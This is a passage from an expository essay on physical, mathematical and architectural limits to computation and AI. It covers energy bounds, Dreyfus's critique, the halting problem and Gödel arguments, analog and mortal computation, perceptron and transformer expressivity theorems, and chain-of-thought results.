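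At the middle value of every range, the transistors use about 5.2 × 10^-17 joules and the wires about 5.5 × 10^-17. Wires account for about half of this total, even though Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for them, because a wire erases nothing when it carries a bit. In chips of the time, sending one bit across the chip took about 600 femtojoules (6 × 10^-13 joules), four times as much as a 16-bit arithmetic operation.

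Ho and colleagues then drew values at random from the ranges many times. Their central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule for 4-bit numbers, or 2.9 × 10^14 for 16-bit ones. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, reached about 1.4 × 10^12. That left room for a 207-fold improvement at 16 bits, and their summary gives a range of 50 to 1,000.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, and Forethought both still use the estimate unchanged. Chips have moved only a little closer to the ceiling for 16-bit arithmetic. A Rubin chip does 4 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts its power at 2.3 kilowatts. That is about 1.7 × 10^12 operations per joule, about 170 times below the ceiling. Nvidia has gained much more efficiency by using shorter numbers.

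Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories also wrote in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) that conventional CMOS was fast approaching practical limits. But limits on CMOS don't apply to all digital machines. Ho and colleagues left out reversible logic, circuits that use light or magnetism to represent bits, and designs that compute inside the memory. Even the limit for CMOS is high. Ho and colleagues calculated that if chips reached it, a year of the world's energy consumption would power about 10^35 operations, roughly 10 billion times the number needed to train GPT-4.

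### Distance and mass

A processor running at 3 gigahertz has a third of a nanosecond for each clock cycle, and light travels 10 centimetres in that time. A part that requests data and needs the answer within one cycle can't get it from more than 5 centimetres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. This limit holds as long as nothing carries information faster than light.

An H100 chip is just under 3 centimetres across and runs at 1.83 gigahertz, so light could cross it several times in a cycle. Signals in its wires are much slower because each wire takes time to charge. Markov reported in 2014 that a signal could no longer cross a whole chip in one cycle, and that 50 to 80 per cent of the gates in fast chips were repeaters, which only boost signals on long wires and do no computing. The speed of light matters more in a data centre, where a signal needs at least 1,000 cycles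 to travel 100 metres. This limits how quickly distant parts can react to each other, but not how much work they can do in total.

Lloyd calculated a limit on the total number of operations a computer can do each second. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E needs a minimum time to change into a clearly different state, and the less energy it has, the longer it takes. A computer therefore can't do more than 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10^16 joules, so its limit is about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. The limit is the same whether one part of the machine performs all the operations or many parts share them.

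This assumes that all the mass becomes energy and that all the energy goes into computing. Lloyd compares the inside of such a computer to a thermonuclear explosion. Just removing its errors would take 4 × 10^26 watts, about the power output of the Sun.

He also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus, and calculated that it could perform 10^40 operations a second. This seems less absurd, since experimenters had already stored bits on single atoms. But at 10^12 bits a second, reading 10^23 bits, about a hundredth of its memory, would take more than 3,000 years.

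### Loose and tight limits

Markov distinguishes loose limits, which are far above anything people can build, from tight ones, which designers run into. Lloyd's limit is very loose. According to Markov, limits of this type would allow Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to continue for another 150 or even 600 years. The industry's own roadmap projected another 10 to 20 years.

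A chip's voltage has both theoretical and practical limits. Chips run at about 0.7 volts. Ho and colleagues cite a theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts, below which a transistor can't switch properly. But below about 0.2 volts, circuits run so slowly and leak so much that they use more energy overall, and some engineers think 0.5 volts is the lowest practical value because transistors also have to deliver enough current. Because energy depends on the square of the voltage, the potential energy saving is nearly 400-fold at the theoretical minimum, about 12-fold at 0.2 volts, and only about twofold at 0.5 volts.

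Markov found few general limits that were reasonably tight. His main example is a result about parallel computers that Fisher published in 1988. If processors are spread over a flat surface, a signal can reach a given processor within t steps only if it starts within a distance proportional to t. The number of processors in that area is proportional to t². Each does at most t steps of work, so no more than about t³ steps can contribute to the answer. A job that takes 10^12 steps on one processor therefore takes at least about 10^4 steps on the flat machine, however many processors it has. Arranging the processors in three dimensions replaces t³ with t⁴ and cuts the minimum to about 10^3.

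This caps the speedups that Gustafson's law predicts. It matters less for jobs such as web search, whose many separate parts hardly need to communicate.

### The smallest transistor

Engineers have also called limits fundamental when they depended on a particular design. In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology published a calculation of the minimum size of the type of transistor that chips still use. In such a transistor, an electrode called the gate switches the current in a channel on and off through a thin layer of insulation. A shorter channel needs thinner insulation for the gate to keep control, but the voltage breaks through insulation that is too thin. Hoeneisen and Mead concluded that the channel couldn't be much shorter than 250 nanometres, about a tenth of the length of the shortest ones then in use.

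Manufacturers reached that size in the late 1990s, and by the mid-2000s they were making channels well under 50 nanometres long, with insulation little more than a nanometre thick. They had lowered the voltage to around one volt, which put less strain on the insulation. When the insulation became so thin that current leaked through it, Intel switched in 2007 to a hafnium-based material that could be thicker without weakening the gate's control. A few years later it began wrapping the gate around a raised fin of silicon.

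The fins also disproved a newer prediction, made in the industry's roadmap in the early 2000s, that leakage would account for most of a processor's power by the end of the decade. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that its share was under 2 per cent. They calculate that a chip with 80 billion of the older, flat transistors would leak about 520 watts, while the same number of fin-shaped ones would leak about 0.01 watts.

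Hoeneisen and Mead were right that too much voltage destroys thin insulation. But their minimum transistor size also depended on assumptions about materials, voltages and the transistor's shape, and later engineers changed all three. *Moore's Law, AI and the pace of progress* repeats a joke about the growing number of people who predict the end of Moore's law.

The size of atoms is a harder limit, because nobody can change it. Markov puts the maximum density at one device per nanometre, even for radical designs. Chips are still some way from this, despite process names like "3-nanometre". Neighbouring gates in such a process are about 48 nanometres apart, and the 2022 roadmap projected that this spacing would shrink only to 38 nanometres by 2037.

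### The brain as an existence proof

A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. It consists of ordinary matter, so physics must allow a 20-watt object to do whatever a brain does. Moravec argued in the same way from birds and animals, but the brain also gives an upper limit on the power needed. If a calculation from Landauer's limit showed that holding a conversation takes a megawatt, the calculation would have to be wrong. To reject this argument, a critic would have to say that the mind depends on something outside physics.

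The fact that the brain runs on about 20 watts doesn't show that a digital machine could do the same things on that much power, because a physical process that uses little energy can take an enormous amount of computation to simulate. A cup of tea contains about 10^25 molecules, which move around without a power supply. A computer that tracked every one would need more storage than the world has. If thinking depended on the brain's chemistry down to individual molecules, copying it digitally would be hopeless. Nobody has shown that it does, and a machine might do the same tasks by a different method, as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

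The energy comparison depends mostly on how much computing the brain does. If it does 10^14 operations a second, as Moravec last estimated, it uses 2 × 10^-13 joules for each, slightly more than Rubin uses for an 8-bit operation at peak speed. Forethought assumes that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations, or about 10^15 a second over 30 years, which would make the brain seven or eight times as efficient as Rubin. Nobody can say which estimate is closer without knowing what program would do the brain's work.

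The brain seems to need far less energy to learn than a large AI model does. It uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in 30 years. A 100-megawatt data centre uses that much in a little over three minutes, and developers train large models for weeks or months. The comparison somewhat favours the brain, because it leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain and the fact that millions of people can use one trained model. Still, it suggests that present training methods use far more energy than physics requires.

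Some people argue instead that the brain's efficiency is already near the practical limit, so machines that match it will have little room to go further. Even if they are right about the brain, the limit applies to the work done per joule, and a machine can use more joules. The data centre's 100 megawatts would power 5 million brains.

### Physical limits and runaway intelligence

Even if machines match people, physics will limit how far they can surpass them. The computer scientist Toby Walsh used this as one of six arguments against a technological singularity, in which machines improve themselves faster and faster. He accepted that AI might surpass people, but doubted that a singularity would follow.

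In *The Singularity May Be Near*, a reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy (2017) said he had made much the same argument two years earlier. He had written that every program needs hardware for memory, communication and processing, so calculations like Lloyd's set strict limits that no future type of hardware will overcome. In 2017 he still accepted these limits, but said they might be too distant to affect how an intelligence explosion looks to us. He also suggested that the constants of physics might change, a much weaker point because the few reported changes are tiny and disputed.

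Forethought's figures support his view of how far away the limits are. It estimates that better chips could multiply the computing available for AI by about a million before reaching Landauer's limit, and that using far more of the Earth's energy to run chips could multiply it by another 100,000. Better software might contribute another factor of 10^12, though this is the most speculative of the three estimates. Multiplied together, they give a factor of 10^23, which would still leave 10^14 if it were a billion times too high.

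Nobody knows how much more intelligent 10^23 times as much computing would make a machine, and the answer must vary with the task. A chess program that examined every variation would use all of the extra computing to look 15 moves further ahead, counting both players' moves. Some tasks also limit how well any machine can perform. Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers, which researchers solved in 2007. Their program plays perfectly, so no amount of extra computing or intelligence could improve its play.

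## Whether being digital is itself the limit

The limits described so far are all quantities, such as storage, speed, energy and distance. Some critics say that improving them would make no difference because the machines would still be digital. They point out that a brain changes smoothly, while a digital machine jumps from state to state. Others rely on theorems about questions that no rule-following machine can answer.

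These arguments are stronger in one way than complaints about small memories. By definition, a digital machine isn't continuous and never will be. The only premise in dispute is that some task requires continuity, which critics have to show.

### Imitating something smooth

Turing accepted that the nervous system isn't a discrete-state machine. A small error in the size of the impulse reaching a nerve cell may greatly change the impulse that leaves it, so a machine that rounds everything off might behave quite differently from a brain.

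His reply used the differential analyser, a machine of the time that solved equations with continuously changing quantities instead of digits. If someone asks a differential analyser for the value of pi, its answer will be slightly off, and a digital computer can't predict by exactly how much. But the computer can give the right sort of answer by choosing at random with suitable probabilities:

| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
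|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 15% | 55% | 19% | 6% |

In Turing's example, an interrogator who sees only typed answers would find it very difficult to tell the digital machine from the continuous one. The example is easy because Turing knew what the right sort of answer looked like, and nobody has a comparable table of answers for a brain. His reply shows that a difference between continuous and digital machines needn't affect the results, but not that anyone can program a computer to imitate a person.

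A digital machine can also follow smooth changes as closely as its user likes. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a quantity that shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. An analog computer, which represents numbers by physical quantities such as voltages, handles this with a circuit whose voltage falls in the same way. A digital computer can start at 1 and take 1 per cent off what remains at each step. After 100 steps it gets 0.3660, while the exact answer is 0.3679. With 1,000 steps of 0.1 per cent, it gets 0.3677.

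In some systems, small errors grow. Turing wrote that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. If brains are like this, no computer will predict exactly what a particular person says next week. But a second, identical brain couldn't either, because it would be subject to slightly different disturbances.

Random disturbances, or noise, also limit how much information a continuous quantity can convey. Suppose a voltage lies between 0 and 1 volt and noise shifts it by about a thousandth of a volt. Only about a thousand levels can be told apart, so 10 bits are enough to record which one it is, and any further bits would record the noise.

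### Dreyfus and his critics

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made a much longer case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. According to Brey (2001), RAND released it over the objections of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the AI researchers Dreyfus criticised. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

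Dreyfus thought this optimism depended on an unjustified assumption that people think in discrete steps, many of them unconscious, which researchers only have to find and program. He quoted physiological evidence that the junctions between nerve cells combine incoming signals by degrees, more like a complex analog device than a switch. He also discussed the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the short strokes at their ends. He wrote that a machine that scanned the lines point by point would perceive them as equal.

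He allowed that some machine might think. Since the brain presumably obeys the laws of physics and chemistry, he reasoned, people ought to be able to build something analogous, perhaps an analog computer made of chemical solutions. He conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate that device by solving the equations that describe it. But nobody knew the equations for the brain, and he expected the calculation to take too long to be practical.

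Because of this concession, Dreyfus needed a further argument about tasks. He divided intelligent activities into four areas and judged how far digital computers could go in each.

| Area | His examples | His verdict on digital computers | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Suitable | Routine |
| Non-formal | Translating natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | Totally intractable | Neural networks on digital computers do both |
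| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, draughts | Suitable | Researchers solved draughts in 2007 |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go | Possible only to a small extent | Programs beat leading players at chess in 1997 and Go in 2016 |

Dreyfus argued that in the non-formal area people rely on ambiguity tolerance, the ability to act sensibly while leaving much of a situation vague. He wrote that the digital computer lacks this ability by definition. His example was betting on a horse. The horse's form matters, but so might an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner, and the list has no obvious end. A computer that considers everything will never finish, and one that leaves things out will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person.

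Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, replied in a long and often insulting memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He pointed out that people who bet on horses also overlook relevant facts and lose money, so requiring a machine never to miss one means requiring superhuman intelligence. He also complained that Dreyfus ignored the size of computers. Even if existing machines were too small for a task, one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might manage it.

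Papert's best point was that a definite symbol can represent something indefinite. A forecaster's computer can represent uncertainty about rain with an exact number, such as a 30 per cent chance. Similarly, an image-recognition program can give a blurred photograph a score of 0.7 for "wolf" and 0.3 for "dog".

Dreyfus's argument depends on treating two properties, having continuous states and tolerating ambiguity, as one. Digital machines will never have continuous states, but he didn't show that translation or pattern recognition requires them. Those tasks may well require tolerating ambiguity, but a digital machine can do that. Digital machines can even reproduce the illusion Dreyfus discussed. In 2013 Astrid Zeman and colleagues trained a digital model of the visual system to judge the lengths of lines, and it misjudged the Müller-Lyer figures much as people do.

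Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. While one of his later papers was in press, Papert arranged for him to play the MIT program MacHack, and he lost. When a newsletter printed the game with his sentence beside it, he protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. That is a fair defence of a claim about what programs lacked at the time, but he had used failures such as their weak chess as evidence that computers were near the limit of what they could do.

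Papert's memo has weaknesses too. He said there was no stagnation in AI, yet programs made little progress on translation or ordinary photographs for decades. Dreyfus was right that Simon's ten years wouldn't be enough, and his doubts about hand-written rules have held up well. His 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, gave more space to an alternative account of intelligence, in which he emphasised people's bodies, needs and situations.

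By the 1992 edition of his book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus treated the attempt to build intelligence from rules and facts as a project that had already failed. He also doubted neural networks, but considered them a different project. In an essay, he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, contrasted researchers who used logic and took problem solving as their model of intelligence with those who used statistics and took learning as theirs. Both groups used digital computers. In 1965 Dreyfus had noted that people learn non-formal skills from examples, and programs eventually learned some of those skills from examples too.

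### The halting problem

The mathematical arguments start from the halting problem, the limit that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. To prove this, suppose a program called Checker could always determine it. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, which reads the text of a program and uses Checker to determine whether that program would stop if it were given its own text. If Checker outputs "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if Checker outputs "runs forever", Contrary stops.

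Now give Contrary its own text. Whichever answer Checker gives about this case, Contrary makes it wrong. So nobody can write Checker.

The proof doesn't depend on speed, storage or materials, so this limit is fundamental. Strictly, the proof concerns machines with unlimited storage. A machine with a fixed store either stops or eventually returns to an earlier state and repeats itself forever, so in principle someone could find out which by waiting. But the Manchester computer of 1950 already had about 10^50,000 possible states, so waiting isn't practical.

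The permanence premise is extremely secure, but the need premise has much less support. A program could test the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Anyone who could always tell whether a program stops would know whether this one does, which would settle Goldbach's conjecture, a problem mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742. People can tell whether some programs stop but not others, and so can software that checks other software, if it may sometimes answer "don't know".

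Papert made the same point about a related result, that no computer can have a general procedure for deciding which statements of standard logic are valid. He added that people can't have one either.

It would be hard to show by observation that people exceed this limit. A person answers only a finite number of questions in a lifetime, and a digital machine could store any finite list of answers in a table. Nobody could compile such a table in practice, but the obstacle would be a lack of knowledge and storage, which the theorem doesn't address.

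### Numbers with infinitely many digits

In theory, a continuous machine can solve the halting problem. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a neural network could answer questions that no digital computer can, if its connection strengths are exact numbers with infinitely many digits.

In a simplified version, every possible program has a number, starting from 1, and one connection in the network has a strength of 0.01101…, whose nth decimal digit is 1 if program n stops and 0 if it runs forever. To determine whether program 3 stops, the network multiplies the strength by ten three times, removing the whole-number part each time. It removes 0, then 1, then 1. The third digit is 1, so program 3 stops.

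All the answers were in the number from the start, so the network hasn't computed them. Nobody knows how to find the right number or could build a part to match it. If an engineer tried to store it as the length of a metal rod about a metre long, the tenth decimal place would be about the width of an atom, so the rod could hold answers for about ten programs. Siegelmann and Sontag also proved that if the connection strengths are ordinary fractions, the networks can compute only what Turing machines can.

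Noise would make the scheme fail even if someone had the right number. Each multiplication by ten also makes any error ten times larger, so an error in the eighth decimal place reaches the first after seven steps. In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that, under fairly general conditions, a fixed amount of noise, however small, leaves such a network no more powerful than a machine with a finite number of states, which can do less than an idealised digital computer with unlimited storage.

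Ulmann and colleagues describe a less restrictive result. If a continuous machine's calculation has to withstand arbitrarily small disturbances, the machine can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. This is consistent with Maass and Orponen's theorem, which holds the noise fixed, because here the machine may be as precise as the calculation requires. Extra precision works like extra storage. Cutting the noise in the earlier example from a thousandth of a volt to a millionth would raise the voltage's capacity from about 10 bits to about 20.

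The equivalence covers the differential analyser, the kind of machine in Turing's example. Shannon described an idealised version in 1941, and mathematicians have since proved that it can compute the same functions as a digital computer, provided it can take longer to produce more decimal places.

Their speeds are harder to compare. An analog machine can run the same calculation ten times as fast if engineers make all its parts respond ten times as quickly, so mathematicians measure its work by how far its quantities travel as they change. By that measure, the idealised analyser and the digital computer can solve the same problems in a reasonable time, meaning one that grows as some power of the problem's size instead of exponentially. An analog machine may still be thousands of times faster at a particular job, which may be important even though both machines can do it.

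### Gödel's theorem and human minds

Some philosophers and scientists have argued that people can do some mathematics that no digital machine can. They rely on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. According to the theorem, if a consistent system of axioms and rules is powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic, and a machine could apply it, then there are statements that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

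Gödel constructed a statement about numbers that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved it, the statement would be false. So a system that proves only truths can't prove the statement, which means the statement is true. The system can't disprove it either, since disproving a true statement would mean proving something false.

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas applied this to minds in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). A machine that produces mathematical truths by fixed rules is a system of this kind. Lucas argued that if such a machine is consistent, we can construct the statement it can't prove and see that it's true. He concluded that no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

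The physicist Roger Penrose developed a similar argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He concluded that mathematical understanding isn't computation, and since he thought it came from the brain, he looked for a physical process that no computer can simulate. The known laws of physics, including quantum mechanics, don't appear to supply such a process, so he suggested that it might belong to an undiscovered theory combining quantum mechanics with gravity.

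Turing had already answered the basic argument in 1950. He wrote that people often give wrong answers too, so they shouldn't be too pleased when a machine does, and that outdoing one machine doesn't mean outdoing them all. Another machine could prove the statement that the first one couldn't by having it as an extra axiom, although there would then be a different statement that the second machine couldn't prove.

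The standard objection to Lucas and Penrose is that seeing that Gödel's statement is true requires knowing that the system is consistent. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including the statement it supposedly can't prove. People can prove that if the system is consistent, the statement is true, but the system can prove that too, so people have an advantage only if they can see that the system is consistent.

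A mathematician can plausibly see that a short list of axioms about arithmetic never leads to a contradiction. But a machine that matched everything a mathematician can do would follow an enormous set of rules, and nobody could read through them and see that they are consistent. Experts can be mistaken even about short lists. In 1902, when the second volume of Gottlob Frege's work was already in press, Bertrand Russell wrote to him to point out a contradiction in the axioms on which Frege had based arithmetic.

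People aren't known to be consistent either. Lucas replied that they are at least selective, because they abandon contradictory beliefs when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent system will prove anything. But programmers can make a machine revise its conclusions too. Turing wrote that a machine that generalises from experience must be expected to make occasional "errors of conclusion", reaching false results even when no part has broken. Gödel's theorem doesn't restrict a machine whose conclusions sometimes contradict each other.

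In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave an example of a sentence that creates the same kind of difficulty for a person: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it's true, but that doesn't make them cleverer than Lucas.

None of this proves that the mind is a computer. Physicists could still discover the new physics Penrose proposed. But even that wouldn't show that digital machines will fail at conversation, medicine or most of mathematics, unless someone also showed that those tasks depend on the new physics.

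### Cheap computation that nobody can copy

A more practical attraction of continuity is that it may save energy. A digital chip needs more than a thousand transistors to multiply two 8-bit numbers, but an analog chip can do it with one component. The current through that component equals the voltage across it times its conductance, a measure of how easily it lets current through. For example, 0.2 volts across a conductance of 3 units gives a current of 0.6 units, and 0.1 volts across a conductance of 5 gives 0.5. When the two wires join, the currents add up to 1.1. The circuit has done two multiplications and an addition without fetching any instructions from memory, and these operations make up most of the computation in a neural network.

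The drawback of analog hardware is that cheap components vary. A component that should have a conductance of 3 might have 3.2 on one chip and 2.9 on another. Engineers can pay for greater precision, or they can train each chip to work with its own variations. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind AlexNet, called the second approach mortal computation in 2022. Settings learned on one chip work only on that chip, so the computation "dies with the hardware", a phrase quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024).

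According to CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), a summary of a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge, ordinary digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing, but this lets exactly the same computation run on different machines. Hinton suggested that computers that learn could drop the requirement that different machines run the same computation, in return for very low power use.

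An analog chip whose parts have unknown peculiarities would need a different way to learn, because backpropagation requires an accurate model of how every part responds. Researchers have devised learning methods that suit analog chips better, but *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) notes that these aren't necessarily competitive with backpropagation on digital hardware.

Mortal computers also can't share knowledge directly. Two identical digital copies of a network can train on different texts and then average their changes. If training would raise a connection strength by 0.04 in one copy and lower it by 0.02 in the other, both can raise it by 0.01. Averaging wouldn't work on two mismatched analog chips, because the same setting has different effects on each. The only way to transfer knowledge from one analog chip to another is to train the second to imitate the first's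 answers.

Teaching of this kind is slow. Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech conveys about 39 bits a second. At that rate, reciting the 405 billion 16-bit parameters of the LLaMa model that passed the imitation game would take more than 5,000 years. Data centres routinely copy files of this size. The comparison overstates the disadvantage of speech, because a pupil can learn something useful without copying the teacher's brain.

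In 2022 Hinton presented mortal computation as a promising direction, but a year later he emphasised the advantages of digital machines in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023). Thousands of copies of a model can each study different data and pool what they learn, which is why, he wrote, chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He concluded that large-scale digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" than biological brains. That judgement is about how much a system can learn in total, but people still need far less text than a language model does to learn to talk.

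Not everyone draws Hinton's conclusion. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that AGI may need mortal computation and that researchers may even have to abandon the separation of software from hardware. If energy were scarce enough, or if people wanted capable machines that run on a few watts, analog hardware could well be the better choice. The energy argument gives a reason why digital machines might use more energy to do a task, but it doesn't identify a task they can't do. Because what one machine has learned can be copied to others, some of that extra energy use is also spread over many users.

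### Integrated information theory

According to integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another and not on what the system does. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to a system of four units and a computer that simulates it. The computer has 117 units, according to *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025). It needs eight updates to reproduce each step, but it goes through the same sequence of states. By the theory's measure, the four units form a single integrated whole, while the computer divides into 24 smaller ones, so the two aren't equivalent in experience. Critics of the theory dispute this, but even if it's right, it doesn't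 predict that computers will fail at tasks, since the computer did everything the four units did. Findlay and colleagues accept that a digital computer could simulate human behaviour, possibly by simulating the brain's nerve cells, without having human experience. Under the theory, the obstacle to consciousness is how conventional computers connect their parts, not that they are digital, since the four units are themselves simple on-off devices. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether machines with other arrangements could be conscious.

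## Proofs that a kind of neural network cannot do something

Some theorems limit only one design, such as a neural network with a single layer or a language model that answers without writing anything down first, whereas the halting problem limits every digital machine. These theorems stay true forever, but only for networks that meet their conditions, and researchers can build or use networks that don't. Critics have often quoted these results as if they applied to all neural networks.

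### Perceptrons and exclusive-or

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, designed a learning machine called the perceptron. The simplest version is a single unit that multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. After each wrong answer, a rule adjusts the weights slightly. If some set of weights gives the right output for every example, the rule eventually finds one.

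For the function called exclusive-or they don't exist. Exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose the weights are a and b and the threshold is t:

| Inputs | Correct output | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t |
| 1, 0 | 1 | a > t |
| 0, 1 | 1 | b > t |
| 1, 1 | 0 | a + b ≤ t |

The two middle rows together require a + b to be more than 2t. Since t isn't negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b must be more than t. This contradicts the last row, so neither more training nor a faster computer can help.

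Two extra units between the inputs and the output solve the problem. The first outputs 1 if at least one input is 1 (both weights are 1 and the threshold is 0.5). The second outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1 (the same weights with a threshold of 1.5). The output unit subtracts the second from the first and has a threshold of 0.5.

| Inputs | First unit | Second unit | Difference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
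| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Extra units like these form a hidden layer.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied a more capable machine than the single unit. It has a layer of detectors and one unit that weighs their outputs. Each detector receives part of an image and can compute anything about that part. Minsky and Papert proved that this machine can tell whether the number of black points in an image is odd only if at least one detector receives every point. For an image of 20 × 20 points, that means a detector with 400 inputs. Exclusive-or is the same problem with two points. They also proved that to tell whether a figure is in one piece, the machine needs detectors that cover more and more points as the image grows. This result counted against the hope of recognising shapes by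 adding up evidence from many small patches.

A network with a hidden layer can tell whether the number of black points is odd without refuting these theorems. One way is to use 400 hidden units for the 400 points. The first outputs 1 if at least one point is black, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output unit adds the first, subtracts the second, adds the third, and so on. Three black points give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means the number is odd. Every hidden unit receives all 400 points, as the theorem requires, so the network has about 160,000 connections, which was a lot in 1969 but is tiny now.

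Researchers in 1969 already knew that hidden layers could compute such functions, but they had no good way to train them. Rosenblatt's rule requires the right output for the unit it adjusts, and nobody knows in advance what a hidden unit should output. Thresholds also make training harder, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, so researchers can't tell whether the change was an improvement. Backpropagation works with units whose outputs change smoothly. The 1986 paper that popularised it used exclusive-or as one of its examples.

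Minsky and Papert had no theorem that ruled out useful networks with many layers. They offered an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. Many people treated the question as closed anyway. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) describes an official version in which Minsky and Papert had shown that neural networks could make no further progress and that researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran argues that this version prevailed because of the rise of symbolic AI, which builds programs from explicit rules and by then had the funding and the authority. Specialists interpreted the proofs in different ways, and the official history changed after neural networks revived in the late 1980s.

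An earlier study, *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993), follows three research groups. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford turned to filters for signals such as telephone calls, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute turned to a robot that planned its actions with symbols. Both groups had begun to change direction before Minsky and Papert's book came out, though the two had been presenting their results for some years. Rosenblatt, who led the third group, died in 1971. The difficulty of training several layers probably did as much as any theorem to end the early work. Papert (1988) made fun of the standard history by retelling it as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial.

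### What a transformer can do in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 126, whether its input is ten tokens or a hundred thousand. Each layer can process all the tokens at the same time, which makes transformers quick to train on graphics processors, but the layers have to run in order. A longer text therefore adds parallel work but no sequential steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), proved how much this restricts a single pass. Their theorem assumes that the number of digits in each of the transformer's internal values grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. Such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which includes adding up a long column of figures. A machine with enough processors could solve any problem in this class in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input. *Transformers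 in Uniform TC0* (2024) extended the result to numbers far more precise than any real model uses.

Tracking five cups seems to be outside this class. Each cup hides a ball of a different colour, and the input is a list of instructions such as "swap cups 2 and 5". Following the swaps one at a time works, but it is quicker to combine neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then combine those in pairs, and so on, which halves the list in each round. A list of 1,000 swaps takes 10 rounds, and a million takes 20. Most specialists believe that no method can handle lists of every length in a fixed number of rounds, but nobody has proved it.

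The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, so it doesn't give a length at which a particular model must fail. A model with 126 layers might well have room for 20 rounds, and a list of a million swaps is longer than most models can read. Whether training would find the halving method is a separate question.

Merrill and Sabharwal expect similar limits on any design parallel enough to train at massive scale. The older LSTM design performs one more sequential step for each additional word, which also makes its training hard to divide among many processors.

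Language models can escape the restriction by writing down intermediate steps. On each pass, the model adds a token to the text, which it then reads on the next pass. If it writes out the positions of the balls after every swap, it has to work out only one swap at a time. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with enough written steps can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows as some power of the problem's size. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a similar result in 2024.

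The network has the same design in both theorems, and only the way people use it has changed. Getting around the limit takes time, because a thousand swaps now take at least a thousand passes, one after another. The theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but they don't guarantee that training will find them.

### Tasks that are too complex for a language model

Sikka and Sikka (2025) drew a much broader conclusion in *Hallucination Stations*. They assumed that a language model does about N² × d operations on a prompt of N tokens, where d is how many numbers represent each token. This count doesn't depend on what the prompt asks. They found that a small Llama model always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on a 17-token prompt, whether the prompt asked for an explanation or posed an algebra puzzle. They reasoned that a model can't correctly do a task that takes more steps than the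 model performs, except by accident.

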